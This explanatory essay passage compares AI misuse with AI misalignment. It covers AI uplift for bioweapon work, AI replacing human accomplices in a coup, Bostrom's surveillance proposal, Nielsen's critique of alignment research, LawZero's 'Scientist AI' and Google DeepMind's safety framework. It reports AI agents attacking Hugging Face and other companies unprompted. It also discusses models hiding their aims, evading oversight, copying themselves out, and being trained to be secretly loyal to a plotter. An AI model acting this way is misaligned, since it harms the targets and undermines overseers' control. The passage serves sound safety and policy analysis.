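AI helps novices much more with work they can do on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four tests where the two could be compared. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, accordingly suggests that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

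AI models often did better alone than novices using them did. On one test of virology troubleshooting, Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports average scores of 22 percent for experts, 28 percent for novices with AI, and 55 to 61 percent for the latest models alone. If AI agents take over more of the thinking, the user's incompetence will matter less, although somebody or something will still have to do the physical work.

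There is little public evidence about how much the newest models help in a laboratory. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection, an AI developer, describes a trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus with either Reflection's model Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither gave material help. But the sample was very small, one participant's result was far from the rest, and nobody did any laboratory work. Reflection also designed the trial to test whether Beam helped more than Kimi K3, not whether either helped more than a search engine.

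Righetti, who co-wrote the novice trial, warned in a post for METR (2026) that such trials may understate the danger because participants are slow to learn how to use AI well. In the 2025 trial, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work for the model to examine, but a determined attacker would have more than eight weeks to learn how to use the model.

Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, gives the best argument for scepticism. An attack takes many steps, and all of them have to work. With seven steps and a 50 percent chance of success at each, the whole plan succeeds less than 1 percent of the time, so an attacker who gets help with a few steps will probably still fail. That is true of any one attacker, but if AI raised the chance to 90 percent at three of the steps, the overall chance would rise from 0.8 to 4.6 percent, making the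 risk to everyone else almost six times as high.

Most of the specialists Transformer interviewed worried more about skilled people than about beginners. A disgruntled virologist has the hands-on skill and can tell when an AI model is wrong. In 2026 Anthropic found that biologists with doctorates drew up much better plans with its model than with the internet alone, though none of the plans was fully workable. Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial with experts, so there is least evidence about the group that AI may help most.

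Developers can refuse to help such people only while they control the model. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the biologist Steph Guerra says that models anyone can download are now about as capable in this area as the leading closed ones, and that removing their safeguards was trivial and cheap. She adds that getting information from a model is only one small step towards an attack, since an attacker would still have to obtain materials, make and test the biological agent, and release it.

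### How many accomplices a tyrant needs

Unlike a lone terrorist, someone who wants to seize power needs soldiers, police officers and officials to cooperate, and they may refuse. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to take over the Soviet government, but elite troops would not storm the parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Suppose each accomplice has a 1 percent chance of refusing and exposing the plot, independently of the others. A plot that needs 1,000 people then has almost no chance of staying secret. With 100 people the chance is 37 percent, and with ten it is 90 percent. Real accomplices don't decide independently. Soldiers watch what other soldiers do, so one unit's refusal can encourage the next, which often makes large plots more fragile.

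AI could replace many of the people a malicious project would otherwise need. *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (Carlini, 2025) uses surveillance as an example. Watching a whole population used to take a huge staff, any of whom might find the work wrong, leak it to the press or refuse to continue. Carlini writes that an AI system "will never refuse to do the work".

A head of state might openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the head of state. Someone inside an AI company might secretly train its models to serve that person, and those models could later run government departments or weapons. Or a few people might keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan, hack and persuade better than their opponents. All three plots could work with AI systems that have no ambitions of their own, as long as the systems are loyal to the plotters.

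Carlini's "never" is too strong for today's models, since some of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face. But these refusals come from training, and whoever controls the training can change it. Copies of one model also tend to act alike, whereas each soldier in an army has their own conscience. The check on a tyrant would then depend on a few dozen engineers and executives instead of a whole army.

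For now, the main reason to doubt this danger is that holding a capital city takes people who can patrol the streets and make arrests, which AI cannot yet do at scale. Armed forces could also require military AI to obey the law rather than a particular commander, and could buy it from several developers so that no one person could corrupt all of it. Opponents of a coup would have AI too, unless the plotters had kept the best systems to themselves.

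If the plotters dismissed the people who might disobey them, they would also have few people left to check whether the AI was obeying. An AI with hidden aims could help them take power and then keep it for itself. A human coup of this kind would therefore make an AI takeover easier.

### How far the numbers could move

AI hardly changes how many people it takes to start an epidemic, since the GovAI model already assumes between one and five. But the number of people able to start one might rise 11-fold if AI becomes good at coaching people through laboratory work, which the 2025 trial suggests it was not at the time. If the same increase applied to a weapon that could end civilization, and newcomers were as willing to use it as everyone else, the median survival time in Sotos's model would fall from 3,900 years to about 350 at the lowest rate of malice considered earlier. With Righetti's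 less willing newcomers, it would fall to about 560 years.

AI could also make each attack worse, so a catastrophe would take fewer attacks. Righetti estimates that if AI helped people find more dangerous viruses as well as make them, expected deaths would rise from 14,000 to 50,000 a year. That estimate is even less certain than the others, with a range from 3,000 to nearly a million.

The number of accomplices needed could fall much further for a coup, from thousands to a few dozen, but only after machines can do most of the work of soldiers and police. Such a coup would be an existential catastrophe only if the regime came to control the whole world and lasted indefinitely. AI might also help the regime last, because dictatorships have often ended when the army changed sides, and an army of machines built to obey the regime would not do that.

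Wider access to the most capable AI systems increases the number of people who could start an epidemic, but it also makes it harder for a few people to overpower everyone else.

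## What follows for where safety effort should go

A remedy for one danger can make another worse, as with access to AI. Such conflicts complicate the argument's last two premises. The fourth is that limiting bad actors may be enough for other technologies but not for AI. The fifth is that safety effort should therefore focus first on the AI itself.

The fourth premise is right that vetting users cannot remove a danger that comes from the AI system itself, but wrong that limiting bad actors is enough for other technologies. Limiting bad actors would not have prevented the 1979 false alarm at NORAD, and it would do little about global warming, because neither required anyone to want a catastrophe.

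### Remedies and the causes they fit

| Cause | Remedies that fit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Malice | Limits on access, screening of staff, police work | A few determined people may slip through, and one may be enough |
| Carelessness | Training, testing, containment, backup safeguards | Nobody can undo the rare accident that spreads by itself |
| Incentives | Treaties, regulation, liability for damage | States and companies may refuse to join, or cheat |
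| An autonomous AI system | Alignment, containment, or not building it | The system may hide its aims, and somebody else may build one |

Malice and carelessness call for different safeguards even when the technology is the same. Several backup safeguards will stop almost every accident, but an attacker who can keep trying may get past them all.

Bostrom considers four ways to protect the world as people keep inventing dangerous things: restricting technology, changing people's motives, stopping crimes before they happen, and giving global institutions the power to make states cooperate. He expects only limited protection from the first two.

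Stopping all invention would sacrifice so much that Bostrom counts it as an existential catastrophe in its own right. Restricting particular technologies makes more sense. He would discourage research on using lasers to enrich uranium, for example, because a cheaper and more compact process would make it easier to build a bomb, and slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly compensate. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needed to own DNA synthesis machines. He also recommends "differential technological development", slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. This can provide more time, but it isn't a lasting solution if attack remains much easier than defence.

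How much changing people's motives would help depends on how many people would have to change. If anyone could build a devastating weapon, halving the number of malicious people would remove only a small part of the risk. If the danger came from two nuclear powers that each feared a first strike, changing a few governments' attitudes could be enough. Bostrom points out that the same weapons would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other the way Finland and Sweden do.

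Making people more altruistic is unlikely to prevent harm that comes from what nearly everybody does. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person a small share of their income but devastates civilization if half of humanity takes it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1 percent might tempt that many people. If people became so much more altruistic that it took a saving of 2 percent, this would prevent the disaster if the action saved them 1.5 percent, but not if it saved them 5 percent.

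Other familiar remedies have similar gaps. The threat of prison does not deter someone who is willing to die. Extra caution by one laboratory achieves little if a less cautious one follows. Bostrom therefore concludes that only very effective policing and global governance could protect against most of the vulnerabilities he describes. Policing deals with individuals and small groups, but not with a government that has reasons to strike first. Policing might also make matters worse, since the bloodiest wars relied on states that were good at taxation, conscription and propaganda. Global governance could restrain such governments. It would also help against lone attackers if a single release could kill billions, because one country that refused to police its citizens would endanger all the others.

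### The price of watching everyone

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what sufficiently effective policing might involve. Everybody would wear a tag with cameras and microphones around the neck. AI software would classify the wearer's activity and send anything suspicious to a human officer, who could ask for an explanation or dispatch the police. At $140 per person a year, watching 8 billion people would cost about $1.1 trillion annually, or roughly 1 percent of world economic output.

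Such a system would have to be extremely reliable. If 8,000 people were willing to attack, as Bostrom's figure of one in a million implies, catching 99 percent of them would leave 80. That would prevent a catastrophe that required 120 separate attacks, but not one that required 12 or only a single attack.

False alarms would also be a problem. Suppose the system correctly identifies 99 percent of the 8,000 plotters and wrongly accuses only one innocent person in a thousand. It would accuse about 8 million innocent people, or about a thousand for every plotter. Bostrom thinks that if nuclear explosions had already destroyed a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for each real plotter. To meet that ratio, the system could wrongly accuse at most about one innocent person in 10,000, which would still send about 800,000 innocent people to prison.

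Bostrom acknowledges serious political dangers. Surveillance could help a despot to crush a rebellion or a majority to persecute people with unpopular beliefs. If a world government fell into the hands of a bad enough movement, no rival state would be left to show a better way. He does not judge whether the benefits outweigh these dangers. But he warns against waiting for a clear threat before deciding, because a reliable system would take years to build and the threat might leave less time.

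The Panopticon is particularly poorly suited to dangers from AI. Its cameras would show what people were doing, but not what an AI system was planning. It would also rely on AI to watch everyone on Earth, and a misaligned system in that role, or a tyrant who controlled it, would be well placed to stay in power. Surveillance meant to stop a lone terrorist could therefore make a permanent dictatorship more likely. Background checks in certain laboratories protect against fewer dangers, but they do not carry this risk.

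### A smaller risk can deserve the next dollar

Even if AI is the only technology that could start a catastrophe by itself, the fifth premise does not follow. The value of extra effort depends on how large a risk is, what share of it the effort would remove, and how much others are already doing.

The numbers in this example are all invented. The chance of an existential catastrophe this century is 5 percent from autonomous AI and 1 percent from people who misuse AI. Society has spent $1 billion on reducing the first risk and $50 million on reducing the second. In both cases, each doubling of total spending removes a tenth of the remaining risk, so progress becomes more expensive as the easier work runs out. A donor has another $10 million to give.

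| Invented example | Autonomous AI | Human misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe | 5% | 1% |
| Money already spent | $1 billion | $50 million |
| Share of the risk that another $10 million removes | 0.15% | 2.7% |
| Fall in the chance of catastrophe, in percentage points | 0.008 | 0.027 |

The donor should spend the $10 million on preventing misuse. Misuse is only a fifth as likely as the larger risk to cause the catastrophe, but the money would do over three times as much good there because it would add 20 percent to what society has already spent, compared with 1 percent for the larger risk.

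As spending on misuse rises, each extra dollar achieves less, and at about $170 million the next dollar would do equal good in either cause. Society would still have spent six times as much on autonomous AI at that point, so putting misuse first does not mean giving it most of the money overall. Which cause should come first also depends on how much the work reduces risk. If each doubling of spending removed only 2 percent of the misuse risk, the donor should choose autonomous AI from the start.

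The calculation does not depend on whether a human or a machine starts the catastrophe. If the labels on the two columns were swapped, the recommendation would switch too. The cause can still matter indirectly. Vold and Harris stress that controlling an AI system is a new problem, and a new problem may well be neglected. But the reason to work on it would then be the neglect, which could end even though the cause would still be a machine.

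The example also assumes that work on one of the two risks leaves the other unchanged, and there is a good argument that this is wrong.

### Nielsen's case against putting alignment first

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. The physicist Nielsen (2025) argued in *ASI existential risk* that much of this research may bring a catastrophe closer. Nielsen thinks the danger lies in the power a superintelligence would provide, whether people or the machine itself used it.

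He starts by observing that a deep understanding of nature is dual-use. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but it also helped physicists build nuclear weapons. A superintelligence would greatly speed up discovery, and it might discover a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easily made technology that could kill all or nearly all of humanity. Nobody knows whether such a recipe exists, but mirror bacteria and an engineered virus are possible candidates.

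An aligned AI system might refuse to give the recipe to a member of a doomsday cult. Nielsen doubts this would protect us for long, because armies and open-source developers would want systems without the same restrictions. He also thinks these less restricted systems are easier to build, because "Understand reality as deeply as possible" is a clear goal, while withholding dangerous truths requires developers to agree on which truths are dangerous.

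Alignment also makes AI more profitable. Nielsen's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, helped develop the method, which made ChatGPT much more polite than earlier chatbots. This contributed to ChatGPT's enormous success, which helped start a race to build superintelligence. Nielsen calls such work "market-supplied safety", because companies will pay for it anyway. He would rather see extra effort go into governance, defences against dangerous technologies, and slowing or pausing AI development.

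He compares the task with fire safety, which requires fire-resistant buildings, alarms and fire brigades as well as safe matches. In 2014 the United States spent about $273 billion on fire protection and lost another $55 billion to fire. A technology as easy to use as fire but a few orders of magnitude more destructive could overwhelm any such defence.

### Replies to Nielsen

In a postscript two months later, Nielsen criticized his own essay. Some readers had taken him to mean that people should build superintelligence without aligning it. He replied that alignment is probably necessary but is a subsidiary goal. He compared it to arm strength for a swimmer with weak arms, who may need stronger ones to reach the Olympics but will not get there by lifting weights alone. He also admitted that a rogue superintelligence does not quite fit his idea of a recipe for ruin, because the first one would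 probably be very expensive to build. He answered the question of what to do instead of alignment with "I wish I knew." His rough test is whether a piece of work makes AI companies more powerful or strengthens the rest of society.

Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected that one superintelligence might dominate everything else. If so, almost everything would depend on its aims, and alignment would be the goal after all. Nielsen answered that alignment would still be only part of what safety required, and that plenty of people would work on it without further encouragement. He suspected that alignment research had made such a system less likely overall, but had also brought forward the date when one might appear.

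Nielsen is right that a catastrophe would be just as bad whoever caused it, but the remedy depends on whether people could control a superintelligence. If they could, governments might agree on what to use it for, as they have agreed on limits for nuclear weapons. If they could not, an agreement about its use would be worthless, and governments would have to agree not to build it.

Nielsen's claim that the market supplies enough alignment is also doubtful. Customers can tell when a chatbot is rude, so companies have good reason to make it polite, but markets are bad at punishing companies for aims that their models hide. METR judged the risk from Anthropic's models to be low mainly because the models lacked the ability to cause a catastrophe, which suggests the market had not yet supplied enough of the kind of alignment that matters most. His argument is much stronger against work that mainly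 improves a product than against work on detecting hidden aims.

### When alignment helps the wrong people

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, examine the conflict between the two dangers more closely. A misaligned system may take power for itself, but an aligned one may help its operators take power. A would-be dictator could hardly get a system to carry out a long plan unless it were at least partly aligned.

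The conflict is avoidable in principle, because a system aligned with everyone's interests would refuse to help one person dominate the rest. But present alignment techniques can also serve narrower or harmful aims. The method that trains a model to be harmless can also train it to serve its owner. Researchers can also make a model more or less honest by directly altering its internal activity. Safety researchers often want a model to accept correction so that they can fix its mistakes, but a model that accepts correction from anyone who controls it will also accept a new and worse purpose.

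In the invented example, $10 million spent on reducing the risk from autonomous AI lowered the chance of catastrophe by about 0.008 percentage points. If the same work also made the systems more useful to malicious people and raised the risk of misuse from 1 to 1.01 percent, the total risk would rise slightly. If the risk of misuse rose only half as much, to 1.005 percent, the total would fall. Nobody has measured this side effect, so Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung can say only that some influential techniques plausibly have it.

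They found fewer such conflicts among political measures. Slowing a race between developers would give everyone more time to deal with both dangers. Independent risk assessments before a model's release, clearer liability for harm, and checks on customers' identities might do the same. Releasing a model's weights is an exception. It would let anyone remove the safeguards, but it would also let independent researchers study the model and make it harder for a few companies to monopolize the technology.

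Whether people misuse AI depends on their motives, their access and how closely others watch them, all of which laws can affect. But laws can no longer do much once somebody has released a misaligned system powerful enough to defeat every government, so political measures against a sudden takeover have to work before the release.

### An AI that only predicts

Another proposal is to build very capable AI that is not an agent, meaning that it would not try to bring anything about. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a version called "Scientist AI". One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities.

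An AI system can subtly influence events through its predictions. If a company rewards a system whenever its election forecasts come true, the system might learn to publish forecasts that discourage one side's voters, because this makes the forecasts more accurate. Bengio and colleagues would instead ask the system what would happen if nobody ever saw the forecast. They also want the training to be independent of the system's effects on the world.

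Yoshua Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) summarizes a mathematical argument for the safety of such a system. During training, the system learns to distinguish "someone claimed that X is true" from "X is true", so it can learn from human writing without adopting the writers' goals. The training rewards it for explaining the data and never for the consequences of its answers. To do serious harm, the system would have to give many dishonest answers that all served the same plan. The training would not encourage this and would penalize the inaccuracy. Under the stated assumptions, a dangerous system is therefore extremely unlikely to emerge.

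Bengio and colleagues would use the predictor to help scientists, to help build more capable AI safely, and to guard AI agents. When an agent proposed an action, the predictor would estimate the probability of harm, and ordinary software would block the action if the probability was too high. The threshold would have to be very low. If agents took a million actions a day and each had a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, about one action a day would cause harm on average.

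Such a predictor would remove the machine agent, but a human agent could still misuse it. An honest answer about which mutations help a virus spread could help both a vaccine researcher and a terrorist. LawZero acknowledges that its safety argument does not cover deliberate misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest that making a very capable AI less agentic lowers the risk of misalignment but raises the risk of misuse, because a system with no goals cannot have the goal of resisting a malicious user. LawZero's design includes separate software that withholds dangerous answers, but anyone who stole the whole system could presumably delete it.

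There is also commercial pressure to make the predictor act. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for a podcast in April 2026, reports that Bengio now believes the predictor could become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. LawZero's published argument does not cover larger agentic systems built on the predictor, though the organization is working on them. Critics have argued, to Wiblin's programme or elsewhere, that the approach may be less sound in practice than on paper and may arrive too late to matter. LawZero's budget gives some support to the worry about timing. The organization had 15 researchers and nearly $30 million in June 2025, according to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025). Training a single leading model already cost about $100 million.

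### How developers and governments divide the work

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* divides the dangers of AI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Mistakes are cases in which an AI system does harm without knowing it. For instance, a system that runs a power grid might overload a line because nobody had told it that the line needed repair.

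The laboratory concentrates on misuse and misalignment. It leaves out mistakes because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing a system in stages and checking its actions before they take effect, already works well against them. It leaves out structural risks because they often require new norms and institutions that a developer can't create alone. This is a sensible choice for a company, but it doesn't imply that these risks are small. If every developer made the same choice, governments would have to do most of the work on structural risks.

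To prevent misuse, DeepMind tests whether a model has dangerous abilities, trains it to refuse harmful requests, restricts access and watches for suspicious use. To guard against misalignment, it tries to train the model well, then limits its permissions and monitors it constantly, as an employer might with an employee who could be a spy. Many of these precautions address both dangers. Strong security around a model's weights, for example, makes it harder for a thief to take them and for the model to copy itself elsewhere. DeepMind also notes that the dangers can combine, since a misaligned model might recruit a criminal to help it escape.

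Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) turns part of this approach into company rules. For misuse, Google looks for models that could substantially help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, or manipulate people on a large scale. For misalignment, it looks for models that understand their situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out their "significantly undermining human control". It also watches for models that could speed up or automate AI research.

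The timing of the safeguards reflects the difference between misuse and misalignment. Google requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a model to outsiders. It requires safeguards against misalignment before risky internal uses also, which makes sense because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from an internal test. For now, Google thinks background checks and access restrictions are enough to stop its own staff from misusing its models. These measures may stop an employee who wants a virus recipe, but they are less likely to stop a senior employee who wants the company's future models to be secretly loyal to him.

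Under the framework, Google may also consider competitors' models when it decides whether a release is acceptable. If another company already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Google's release would add little risk. Each company could reason this way without being careless, and the least cautious one would then set the standard for all of them. Google stresses that many of its precautions will protect society only if other developers adopt similar ones.

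Recent regulation also covers both people misusing AI and AI acting outside human control. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. It defines these as risks of incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident may involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, one that evades its developer's control, or one that acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be murder or theft if a person did it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, lists loss of control alongside weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

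It is harder to find out how much effort each danger receives. Stephen McAleese, who tracks the field, estimated in 2025 that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety and about 500 on governance and other non-technical work. These figures do not separate misuse from misalignment, and many people work on both. A donor repeating the earlier calculation with real numbers would struggle to fill in even the row for money already spent.

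### What the experts expect

A survey of 75 researchers in AI safety and governance, published in 2021, did not settle which danger is larger. Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked them about the most likely routes to an existential catastrophe from AI, including a takeover by a superintelligence, a slower loss of human influence, war and deliberate misuse. The researchers disagreed considerably about which was most likely, and most had little confidence in their own answers.

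Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Bengio and colleagues cite the results as evidence that many researchers see more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome, including extinction, from superintelligence. Nearly three-quarters of respondents thought that dangerous groups using AI to make things like engineered viruses deserved substantial or extreme concern, and about as many said the same of authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. These answers measure concern rather than probability, and the scenarios need not be existential.

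Both surveys took place before AI agents attacked real companies without anyone asking them to, so the same people might answer differently now. Experts on AI may also know less about terrorists and dictators than about neural networks. Even an accurate ranking of the dangers would give a donor only the first row of the table, because neither survey included a question about how much of each risk another $10 million would remove.
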